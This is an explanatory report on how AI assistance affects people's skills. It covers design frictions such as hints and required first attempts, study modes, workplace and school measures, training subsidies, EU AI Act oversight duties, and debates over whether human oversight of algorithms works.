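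System design means deciding how the parts of a program should fit together, such as where a shop stores its orders and what happens if the payment service fails. A poor design can pass every test and cause trouble only two years later, when the shop expands into another country and nobody can change the tax rules safely. Design skill is therefore valuable for oversight, because an AI's mistake may not become apparent until it is hard to fix. The skill is also hard to maintain with a few hours of exercises, because people learn a lot about design by living with the results of their decisions.

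Problem specification, deciding exactly what a program should do, may become more important as AI improves. Margondai and colleagues expect people's work to move towards specification and checking, though they say this shift is barely visible in employment data so far. In the earlier online shop example, even flawless code could refund the wrong amount if the specification left out vouchers. A good agent might ask about vouchers, but people would still have to understand the question and know what the business wants. People practise specification whenever they give an agent a task, so employers may not need to set aside extra hours for it. But people will improve only if they find out when their instructions were wrong, which may take months.

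## Can AI tools be designed to keep people skilled?

Employers can set aside hours for practice, but designers could also build practice into the AI tool itself. For example, a chatbot might give a hint before an answer or ask for the user's own attempt first. Some of these designs are meant to give people the practice that builds a skill, and others are meant to stop people accepting wrong answers. The same design may not do both. Whether people accept wrong answers is much easier to study, because researchers can plant one and count how many people accept it within an hour.

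### Hints before answers

A tool that gives hints leaves users to finish the work themselves, which should reduce never-skilling. The guided tutor in the Turkish school worked this way, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had studied with only a textbook.

An AI tool can sometimes teach people more by giving them the answer than by withholding it. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI help with writing improved people's later unassisted work when the AI gave them useful examples. A beginner who has never seen a good job application may learn more by reading one than by answering questions about what to put in it.

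In an extreme version, the AI replies only with questions. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested this and five other kinds of friction, meaning extra effort deliberately required of the user, with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One chatbot required users to draft an answer before it replied, and another required a prompt of at least 20 words. A third blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once.

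All six designs took people longer and felt like more work than an ordinary chatbot, and all six made people feel that the writing was more their own. The designs varied in how they affected people's memory of the material. Even holding down keys increased the sense of ownership, so that feeling is a poor sign that someone has thought harder. Chen and Gero conclude that friction helps when the effort goes into forming or interpreting an answer, but gets in the way when it goes into managing the interface.

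### A required first attempt

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation, with measures such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied the idea to AI advice, and many later designs build on its experiment. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

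Some people saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove. It combines the three kinds of forcing because their results did not differ significantly.

| | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right on all questions |
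|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter but did not raise overall accuracy, and people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. If that difference is real, forcing also led people to reject some good advice. On a stricter measure that also required the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

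People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their satisfaction fell less than later summaries suggest. Their agreement that they would like to use the system frequently was 3.62 out of 5, down from 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The fall was statistically significant only among the half of participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking (3.75 to 3.44). Buçinca and colleagues say these people also gained most from forcing, but both halves improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

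Later tests have been less encouraging. Jones and colleagues found that a persuasive AI can still talk people out of a correct answer they have already committed to. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing on AI plans, which list an AI's planned steps. In the study, 214 people judged plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging them, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both and some about neither.

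People who answered questions about a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered questions about a changed step, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group that answered no questions. The two analyses conflict, so the experiment is poor evidence that either kind of question helps. Participants thought the questions about a changed step were more helpful, although the group that answered them had the highest rate of over-reliance.

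Su and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested a gentler way of requiring a first attempt with 398 people, who wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group began with a tutor-like assistant and could ask the AI to write text only once their own draft contained a position and a supporting argument. For a fourth group, the same feature unlocked after delays matched to those in the third group. Everyone then judged, without AI, whether eight AI-written passages on the same topic contained mistakes.

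| | Time writing | Time judging passages | Share of essay copied from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 min | 21.0 min | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 47% |
| Unlocked by own argument | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 27% |
| Unlocked by timer | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 25% |

The people who had to make an argument first wrote more of their essays themselves. They judged the passages faster but no more accurately, with average accuracy between 62% and 66% in every group. Su and colleagues suggest that thinking about the topic early made the later judging quicker. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for the group without AI, who did all the thinking themselves and still took 21 minutes.

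The timer group is also a weak comparison. Su and colleagues recruited it later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members never received the unlock. The experiment shows that a tool can get people to start the work themselves, but it doesn't show that they become better at finding mistakes.

### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Explanations could help people learn and check the AI, but just showing one seems to do little. In the meal experiment, everyone who got the AI's advice right away also got an explanation, yet when the AI was wrong, they still followed it 64% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased people's confidence in an AI without making them less likely to accept its errors.

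Explanations may work better when users have to request them, because asking takes some thought. But the coding trials conflict on this, so designers can't assume that an "explain" button protects skill.

Showing an AI's uncertainty is meant to direct people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. One version of the meal experiment showed people the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but this made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone.

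The usefulness of highlighting uncertain code may depend on the kind of uncertainty shown. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) cites a code completion study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who tested two ways of highlighting parts of an AI's code. Highlighting the parts that a programmer would probably need to edit led to faster and better-targeted edits. Highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned a lower probability did not help. A model can assign a low probability to an unusual variable name that works, and a high probability to a common mistake.

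Even good highlighting has a possible drawback. Suppose it marks 5% of a program's lines and those lines contain 80% of the bugs. A reviewer who reads only the marked lines saves a lot of time but misses the other 20% of the bugs, and may get less practice at finding bugs without the marks.

### Support that fades

A tool could give beginners a lot of help and then withdraw it as they improve, so that they don't depend on it permanently. Riva and colleagues describe a framework that recommends this, but only as an untested proposal.

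The toy model of practice and forgetting shows why gradually reducing AI help might work. If a novice does 30% of the work by hand for four months, 60% for the next four and all of it for the last four, their skill after a year is 0.52. The figure is 0.22 for a novice who stays at 30% and 0.72 for one who does everything by hand from the start. The model assumes that the help itself teaches nothing, so novices could end up more skilled with a tool that gives good hints.

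It is hard to know when to withdraw AI help. Wu and colleagues tried to predict how well people would solve logic puzzles alone from how well they had done while AI help was available. The predictions were too high for people who had used the help and too low for people who had not. A tool that based the decision on assisted performance would therefore withdraw help too early from the people who relied on it most. To measure what people can do alone, a tool would need to set some tasks without help, which users may resent if they are trying to get work done.

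### Showing what an agent changed

A programmer who supervises an agent may not need hints, but still needs to know what the agent has done to the program. Vibe-GUIDE, which Chou and colleagues presented in September 2026, addresses this with a map of the program beside the chat. Each box represents something the program does, such as detecting duplicate payments, and arrows show how the parts work together. A box blinks while the agent works on it and stays highlighted after a change. Programmers can click a box for details or use it to request a change.

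Chou and colleagues gave 16 developers the same agent, randomly assigning eight to use it with the map and eight with only the chat. All 16 then added three features to a text-formatting program, each building on the one before, and took a test on how the program worked.

The map did not clearly improve understanding. When developers answered questions about the features they had just built, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. The sample was so small that the result is compatible with map users outscoring the others about three-quarters of the time, and also with the others outscoring map users that often. All of the developers' programs passed the automatic tests, so test results again could not distinguish those who understood their code from those who didn't.

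The groups may have understood different things. Both earned 44 points on these questions, but 37 of the map group's points were for how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 of the chat group's. The chat group earned more points for knowing where particular code was. The map group's knowledge may be more useful, since a programmer can search for the location of code more easily than they can work out how five parts fit together. The chat group also slowed down by a median of 4.5 minutes on the later tasks, while the map group slowed by 0.4 minutes. Chou and colleagues had not planned that comparison and looked at many measures, so another study needs to confirm it.

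The test also measured assisted performance, because developers could keep looking at their interface, and map users could have read some relationships directly off the map. Three runs of an AI model marked the answers, a fourth settled disagreements, and no person marked them independently. All eight map users acknowledged accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Chou and colleagues think this was partly because of the tasks, since developers could paste the whole description into the agent without understanding the program.

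Other tools attach explanations to generated code or draw diagrams of which functions call each other, but Chou and colleagues say that these don't keep a shared map up to date while an agent works. Showing users the changes is evidently not enough. In the noughts-and-crosses experiment, students whose agent summarised its work and let them review every edit still understood their programs less well than students who used a chatbot.

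Balepur and colleagues also found that students understood their programs better when the agent had written simpler code. This is only a correlation, but if simpler code is the cause, companies could train agents to write it. That would help people supervise agents without slowing them down.

### Learning modes

The major AI companies have put some of these ideas into their chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, gives hints, adjusts to the student's level and sets quizzes. At launch, study mode was the ordinary model with special instructions, and OpenAI warned that it could behave inconsistently.

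Anthropic had introduced a learning mode for Claude a few months earlier, in April 2025. Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer step by step* says both modes use questions to guide users towards their own solution. Google's equivalent for Gemini is Guided Learning, and Su and colleagues used its instructions for their tutor-like assistant.

The best evidence that any of these modes improves later performance comes from OpenAI's own trial, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). The trial followed more than 300 college students as they prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used one of two versions of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes, and others used resources such as Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. Students who used study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics.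 In neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

This is encouraging, but no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show that study mode itself was responsible for the gain. Ordinary ChatGPT raised the Middlebury students' scores on their first test by about 12% in relative terms. The subjects and tests were different, but study mode's 15% gain is not obviously better.

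OpenAI says the most important question is whether such gains last, and its trial did not establish that. The company is now working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had published no long-term results. SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* reports that OpenAI has since said some of its questions "may take years to answer well".

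OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 students took part in a newer experiment with Bocconi University, and that access to ChatGPT improved the quality of their assignment. This result concerns performance with AI assistance rather than whether students stay skilled without it.

The closest evidence on Guided Learning comes from the essay experiment, where people who had used it were no more accurate when they later judged passages alone. But the experiment tested their ability to find errors, and Guided Learning might still help someone learn a subject.

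### Why users choose the fast answer

Students can turn off OpenAI's study mode in the middle of a conversation. The company presents this as flexibility, and it is useful to someone who has understood the method and only needs a date. But it also means the mode protects students only while they choose to keep it on. A student with an essay due at midnight can turn it off and ask for the essay.

The people who need friction most may also be the most likely to reject it. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers using AI for ideas, describes one participant who rejected friction and pasted the AI's output word for word when nothing prevented it. Programmers seem to have a similar preference, since most of the students who understood their game less well after using an agent still preferred the agent.

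Companies have little commercial reason to slow their products down. A user notices a delay immediately but may not notice a lost skill for a year, if ever. If one company's coding assistant asks users to try a problem themselves first, customers can move to a rival that doesn't, in which case the company loses revenue and those customers get no extra practice.

Separate products for learners don't solve this problem. Watkins complains in *OpenAI's Education Pitch Has a Free Version Problem* that OpenAI had no plan to move students from the free version of ChatGPT to the education version it sells to universities. The free version has included study mode since that mode launched, but students still have to choose it.

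However, users don't always dislike friction. In the essay experiment, people who had to make an argument first reported more effort than those with an ordinary chatbot, but not significantly more frustration or disruption. Of the 98 who unlocked the AI's ability to write for them, 52 never asked it to. Participants earned $30 for about an hour's study and couldn't paste in text from another chatbot, so they had less reason to hurry than someone at work. Still, the result suggests that people may keep using a helpful tutor once they have started, and that making it the default could matter as much as whether users can turn it off.

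### Competence or stakes?

Designers could reduce the annoyance by adding friction only where it is useful. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it would substantially improve the decision, based on the AI's uncertainty and the person using it. The purpose of the friction determines whether designers should give more weight to the user's competence or to the stakes.

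If the aim is to catch mistakes, whether to require a first attempt depends mostly on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose an attempt takes an engineer six minutes, which costs $10 at $100 an hour. Suppose also that the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and that the attempt helps the engineer catch an extra 16% of those errors, which is the fall in over-reliance in the meal experiment. Catching one extra error then takes about 313 attempts (1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.16)) and costs about $3,130. That is worth spending on a change that could send thousands of wrong refunds, but not on a change to the colour of a button.

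If the aim is to build skill, the user's current competence matters most. A novice can learn from spending six minutes trying to solve a problem, even if the AI would have been right every time, but an expert may learn nothing from solving a familiar problem again.

Suppose the online shop from earlier refunds some customers twice because the payment company sometimes repeats a message. A coding assistant could handle this bug differently for a novice than for an expert.

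The assistant asks the novice what might cause two refunds. The novice guesses that customers are clicking the button twice. The assistant leaves the guess uncorrected and suggests comparing the refund times with the payment company's messages. The novice finds that each extra refund follows a repeated message, and writes a check for repeats. The assistant reviews the check and explains anything the novice has missed. Once the novice has traced several similar faults alone, the assistant gives hints only when asked.

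For the expert, the assistant finds the cause and writes the fix immediately. Because money is at stake, before showing the code it asks the expert to predict what should happen when the same message arrives twice, and when a customer returns two £15 shirts on the same day. The expert predicts one refund in the first case and two in the second. The assistant then runs both cases. If its fix treats any two refunds of the same amount to the same customer as duplicates, it will wrongly block the second shirt's refund, and the expert will see the mistake because the result doesn't match the prediction.

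| Task | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Change a button's colour | Make the change | Make the change |
| Fix the double refunds | Hints, first attempt, then review | Immediate fix, after the expert predicts the results |
| Double refunds are going out now | Stop refunds with an experienced colleague's approval, then teach | Stop refunds, then fix |

When a problem is urgent, there is reason to fix it first and teach later. Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which early access to AI helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could make their thinking worse when they had enough. If a fault in a program is losing a shop money, a novice can use AI to fix it quickly and investigate the fault afterward in a copy of the program.

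The assistant would also have to judge competence skill by skill, because an engineer with 20 years' experience in payments may be a beginner with a new library. Job titles would be a poor guide, and so would asking users, since those in a hurry could claim expertise they lack.

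## What can employers, schools and governments do?

Users can switch off a learning mode, and companies that sell AI tools risk losing customers if they make those tools slower. Employers, schools and governments can more easily require practice, because they set working hours, exams and laws. But they have few tested measures. Riva and colleagues discuss five ways for organisations to protect their staff's knowledge, which they describe as proposals rather than established methods.

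### At work

An employer could try any of the measures below. The $4,000 comes from the earlier invented example.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Deskilling | $4,000 per engineer for 40 hours a year | Older research on practice, but no long trial with programmers |
| Explaining code before merging it | Cognitive debt, missed errors | A few minutes per change | Questions can reveal poor understanding, but may not improve it |
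| Outage drills | Dependence on the AI being available | Lost output during the drill | Real outages and a small diary study |
| Protected junior posts | Never-skilling | The employer's loss on each post | None specific to AI |
| Tests of unassisted skill | Unnoticed deskilling | Staff time and possibly trust | Researchers use them, but few employers seem to |

Scheduled work without AI will help most if people practise the skills that fade fastest. If programmers' skills fade in the same way as the airline pilots' did, programmers should spend this time tracing varied, unfamiliar faults through a large program instead of writing simple functions.

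Aviation has the best-known precedent. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged, but did not require, airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. Three years later the US transport department's inspector general found that the agency couldn't tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it is hard to judge whether the advice worked. Airlines also have to test their pilots regularly in simulators, while software companies have no equivalent duty to test their programmers.

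Asking engineers to explain their code before they merge it (add it to the shared program) could take nearly as much time as scheduled practice. If an engineer submits 200 changes a year and each explanation takes ten minutes, that is about 33 hours a year, plus the listener's time. Limiting the rule to the fifth of changes that affect money, security or customer data would cut this to under seven hours. The rule should prevent engineers from reading out an explanation that the agent wrote. The choice of question also matters, because agent users in the noughts-and-crosses experiment did worse at saying what a piece of code was for, but no worse at predicting what a change would do.

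An outage drill would show whether a team can keep working when its AI is unavailable. The South Koreans who gave up language models for four days often postponed their work, so a drill should include tasks that can't wait, such as fixing a fault that customers have reported. Software companies already accept this kind of disruption for other reasons. Netflix, for example, built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random so that engineers have to design systems that keep running when a server fails.

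Companies have said little in public about adopting these measures to protect skills, but there are a few related examples. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would hold at least one interview round in person to check that candidates know the fundamentals. This tests unassisted skill once, before the person starts work. Cloudflare said it aimed to hire 1,111 interns in 2026, although an internship doesn't guarantee a junior job afterwards. A few Anthropic employees worked without Claude to keep in practice, but they did so by choice.

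### Testing skill without spying on staff

An employer who looks only at AI-assisted work can easily misjudge what staff have learned. Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, describe a trial in which almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group consultants did unfamiliar data science tasks. Those given AI performed better, but were less able to answer technical questions about the new skills or identify the AI's limitations. They were also more confident in what AI could do.

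Regular tests without AI would show whether staff are losing skills, but an employer could also use the results to decide whom to dismiss. AI tools may record every request, so a manager could combine test scores with how often each person asked for help. Staff would then have good reason to hide their use of AI or to neglect their work while studying for the test.

Short tests are also a poor way to judge individuals. Suppose an engineer can solve 70% of a certain kind of debugging problem and takes two ten-problem tests a year apart. Even if the engineer's ability doesn't change, the second score will be at least two problems lower almost a quarter of the time. For a team of 50 such engineers, the average would rarely change by more than about 6 percentage points by chance. An employer who wants to know whether skills are fading could therefore collect only team averages and let each person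 see their own score privately. This wouldn't be enough for pilots or surgeons, whose individual competence affects public safety.

Sánchez suggests that medical units could regularly audit the work doctors do without AI and track how often doctors override its recommendations. But a doctor who never overrides the AI may be accepting everything uncritically, or may have an accurate AI and easy cases. Sánchez therefore recommends studying override rates alongside clinical audits and not judging performance by override rates alone. Both indicators still need testing, and nobody knows how often a unit would have to run the audits or how large a decline the audits could detect.

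### Exams and the order of teaching

Schools and universities can use supervised assessment to avoid giving students qualifications for skills they don't have. According to *AI In Dental Education*, if dental students can progress without being able to reason independently of AI, the fault lies with the design of the course and its assessments, not the students.

Supervising exams takes staff time. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 200 students takes 50 hours. A three-hour written exam can't test whether someone can manage a month-long project. An exam may also reveal a lack of skill without preventing it, as it did for the Turkish students who practised with the plain chatbot. Frequent short tests might do more good, because they also give students practice at recalling the material.

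Some medical educators want students to learn the basics before they use AI. Cottingham's *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* reports on a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article by Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and colleagues. The article describes three ways never-skilling, or failing to acquire a skill in the first place, could happen. Students may not develop clinical reasoning because AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust its output and when to check it. They may also become unable to monitor their own reasoning and notice when they are unsure.

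Liu and colleagues propose training in stages. Students would first show that they can reason independently, then use AI in exercises that require them to find and correct its mistakes, and later learn when to rely on it and when to rely on themselves. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons for medicine from aviation, suggests that trainees should perhaps not use AI in clinical care until they have basic competence, and that hospitals should monitor their skills over time.

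Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, thinks AI harms skills when it replaces mental effort but may build them when it demands effort. Turner's team had an AI application ready for a clinical skills course in autumn 2022, and students at the college now use AI from their first year. When students used ChatGPT to write assigned reflections on their work, Turner adapted an AI coach to guide them through the reflection instead of banning AI. The results are still under review.

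According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, the *Nature Medicine* proposal rests partly on research showing that guidance that helps beginners can become useless or distracting once they know more. On its own, this finding supports giving beginners more guidance, so it justifies keeping AI from them only if the AI does their thinking for them. The paper also points out that a doctor with decades of experience may still be a beginner when faced with a rare illness. One competence test at the end of training therefore can't show that a doctor no longer needs to practise reasoning without AI.

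There is little evidence about which order works better. Turner told Cottingham that "the research hasn't actually been done yet". The Polish study of trainee endoscopists slightly favours starting with AI, but it was very small. The second stage of Liu's proposal has somewhat better support, since in Jones and colleagues' experiment, feedback on an AI's errors made students less likely to accept the next error. Sánchez suggests testing the order directly by randomly choosing which hospital training programmes give junior doctors early access to AI, then later comparing how well doctors from the two groups of programmes reason without it.

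### Paying for beginners' training

Governments could help pay for training that benefits society but not the employer. In the earlier example, where the employer lost £10,000 by hiring a junior programmer and society gained £40,000, a £12,000 subsidy would make the hire worthwhile for the employer.

The government would also have to pay employers who would have hired a junior anyway. Suppose employers would fill 80 junior posts without a subsidy and 100 with one. The government spends £1.2 million to create 20 extra posts, or £60,000 for each. Most of this money moves from taxpayers to employers, but taxes discourage some work and investment. If that loss comes to 25p per pound raised, each extra post costs society £15,000, which is less than the £40,000 gain.

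A subsidy for a junior programmer's post wouldn't guarantee that the junior learns anything. The government could hold back part of the money until the junior passes a test without AI, though employers might then choose only juniors who were likely to pass. A levy could spread the cost of training more fairly. In 2017 Britain began charging large employers 0.5% of their pay bill to fund apprenticeships, so companies that hire trained people from elsewhere also contribute. But if AI will soon do experienced programmers' work as well, both schemes would fund training in skills that employers no longer need.

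International organisations have given more general advice. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, recommended in 2019 that governments help people learn to use AI and support workers through training. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, recommended in 2023 that schools set a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class. Neither recommendation is binding, and a minimum age doesn't help adults who are learning to program.

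### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with reliance in two main places. One is Article 4, which covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. From February 2025, it required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The EU weakened this duty in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

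In the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explain that strict duties didn't suit every company and were a burden especially on smaller ones. The European Commission had wanted to go further and drop the direct duty on companies. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 569 to 45 for amendments that included a duty to help improve staff's AI literacy.

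Even the stricter version would have done little about deskilling, because people can understand AI and still lose the skills it replaces. A company could teach its accountants how chatbots make mistakes, and the accountants could still forget how to value an asset.

AI literacy training may not stop people from accepting errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Some received unaltered advice from a language model, while others received advice with serious mistakes in three of six cases. The doctors given faulty advice reasoned less accurately, so the course evidently didn't remove the problem. It may have reduced it, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

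The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. When an organisation uses AI to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

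Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a duty to preserve skill. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation whose overseers have lost the relevant skill could therefore be breaking the law, although the Act doesn't specify how to test their competence.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant isn't on the high-risk list, so the duties won't normally apply when programmers use one.

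Awareness is also a weak remedy for automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the Act's awareness requirement difficult to enforce and says the Act puts too much of the responsibility on the makers of AI systems. An overseer may accept errors because the employer allows only 30 seconds per case. The maker can't control that limit, and a warning label about automation bias would do little to help the overseer.

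### Can oversight laws make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm when people are unable to provide the oversight they require. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, such as algorithms used to estimate for judges whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require a person to have discretion over the decision, and others call for "meaningful" oversight.

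Green argues that an agency can get round a ban on purely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without examining it. Giving that person discretion to overrule the algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because people often accept its bad advice and reject its good advice. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule algorithms more readily, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, and the remedies they suggest, such as explanations, often don't help people catch errors.

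Requiring human oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable if the overseers can't do their job. Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm gets 10% of decisions wrong, and the public would tolerate 4%. The agency promises that its staff will catch 60% of the errors, which would bring the rate down to 4%. If they catch only 20%, the rate is 8%, twice what the public would tolerate. When someone complains, the agency can also blame the employee who approved the decision instead of the managers who chose the algorithm.

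Green sees this false reassurance in a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can only improve decisions by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use them if they may only support decisions a judge would have made anyway.

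Green would keep people involved in government decisions that use algorithms, but would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If people need to overrule an algorithm often because it is inaccurate, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

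Later researchers mostly accept Green's warning but try to identify when oversight can succeed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions: overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough information to judge it, control over their own actions, and the right intentions, including a willingness to do the job carefully. A tired official who approves 300 cases a day might have the power to change outcomes but meet none of the other three conditions.

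*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes approving decisions from overseeing a system. The test in the EU's data protection law is whether a person took part in a decision, and approval without real review may formally satisfy it. The AI Act requires effective oversight. Someone who watches for unusual patterns and can stop the system may oversee it more effectively than someone who has to sign every decision.

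Other evidence suggests that Green's conclusion is too general. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved on an AI's results when they were better at the task than the AI. Skill may also help people resist bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be. The experiment suggests that keeping skilled people improves oversight but won't make it reliable.

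Governments could therefore require evidence that overseers catch errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls for such evaluation but warns that compliance is hard to define. An agency could plant known errors and count how many its overseers catch. Airports already test screeners similarly, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, and the agency would need to remove any that overseers missed before those errors affected anyone. Green's own remedy also requires skilled people, because someone has to judge the evidence an agency presents.

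### Is deskilling an overlooked AI risk?

AI companies publish much less about whether their models weaken people's skills than about whether they could help someone build a weapon. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched technical documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. The documents regularly discussed hate speech, harmful content and malicious use, but paid very little attention to deskilling or addiction to AI. At leading AI conferences in 2025, about 10 of 18,000 papers dealt with cognitive or mental health. Two were about addiction and none was about deskilling.

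Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect. Regulations already cover some other harms, and companies profit when people use their products more. The loss of a skill is also harder to recognise than a violent image, because it may take years to appear and can't be seen in a single reply. Chalkidis and Søgaard want companies to train models to ask users questions that make them think, and to encourage people to take breaks. They also call for information campaigns and regulation, because companies have little financial reason to make these changes. They propose a compulsory limit on use, but a time limit would treat a student who asks for hints the same as one who copies answers.

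The count covers only what AI engineers publish, so it leaves out the medical, psychology, economics and education journals where much of the research on lost skills appears. It relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it could also miss papers that use other terms. Chalkidis and Søgaard also overstate the evidence of harm. They rely on the brain-activity study, surveys of critical thinking and the Polish colonoscopy study, none of which can establish that AI caused a lasting loss of skill. They acknowledge some of these weaknesses when discussing limitations.

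Their case for more attention is still reasonable, since a risk can deserve study before anyone has proved it. Adopting strict rules now is harder to justify, because the best evidence of AI's benefits in medicine is much stronger than the evidence of lost skill. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez describes, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. A rule that kept AI out of screening to preserve doctors' skills could therefore lead doctors to miss cancers. Doctors could instead practise on old scans with known diagnoses, without putting patients at risk.

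Waiting would also give researchers time to find out which measures work. A group at Syracuse University, for example, is piloting one study of beginners who learn to program with AI and another of experienced developers who use it in their work. But a lack of evidence of harm doesn't establish safety. Sánchez points out that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect harm.

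Some measurements must be made early, because nobody can go back and test what people could do before they used AI. A hospital can record its doctors' unassisted performance before it installs a new system, and a company could give a new agent to half of its engineers first, as in the study of programmers proposed earlier. Neither would have to ban anything, and both would learn more than from a survey years later.
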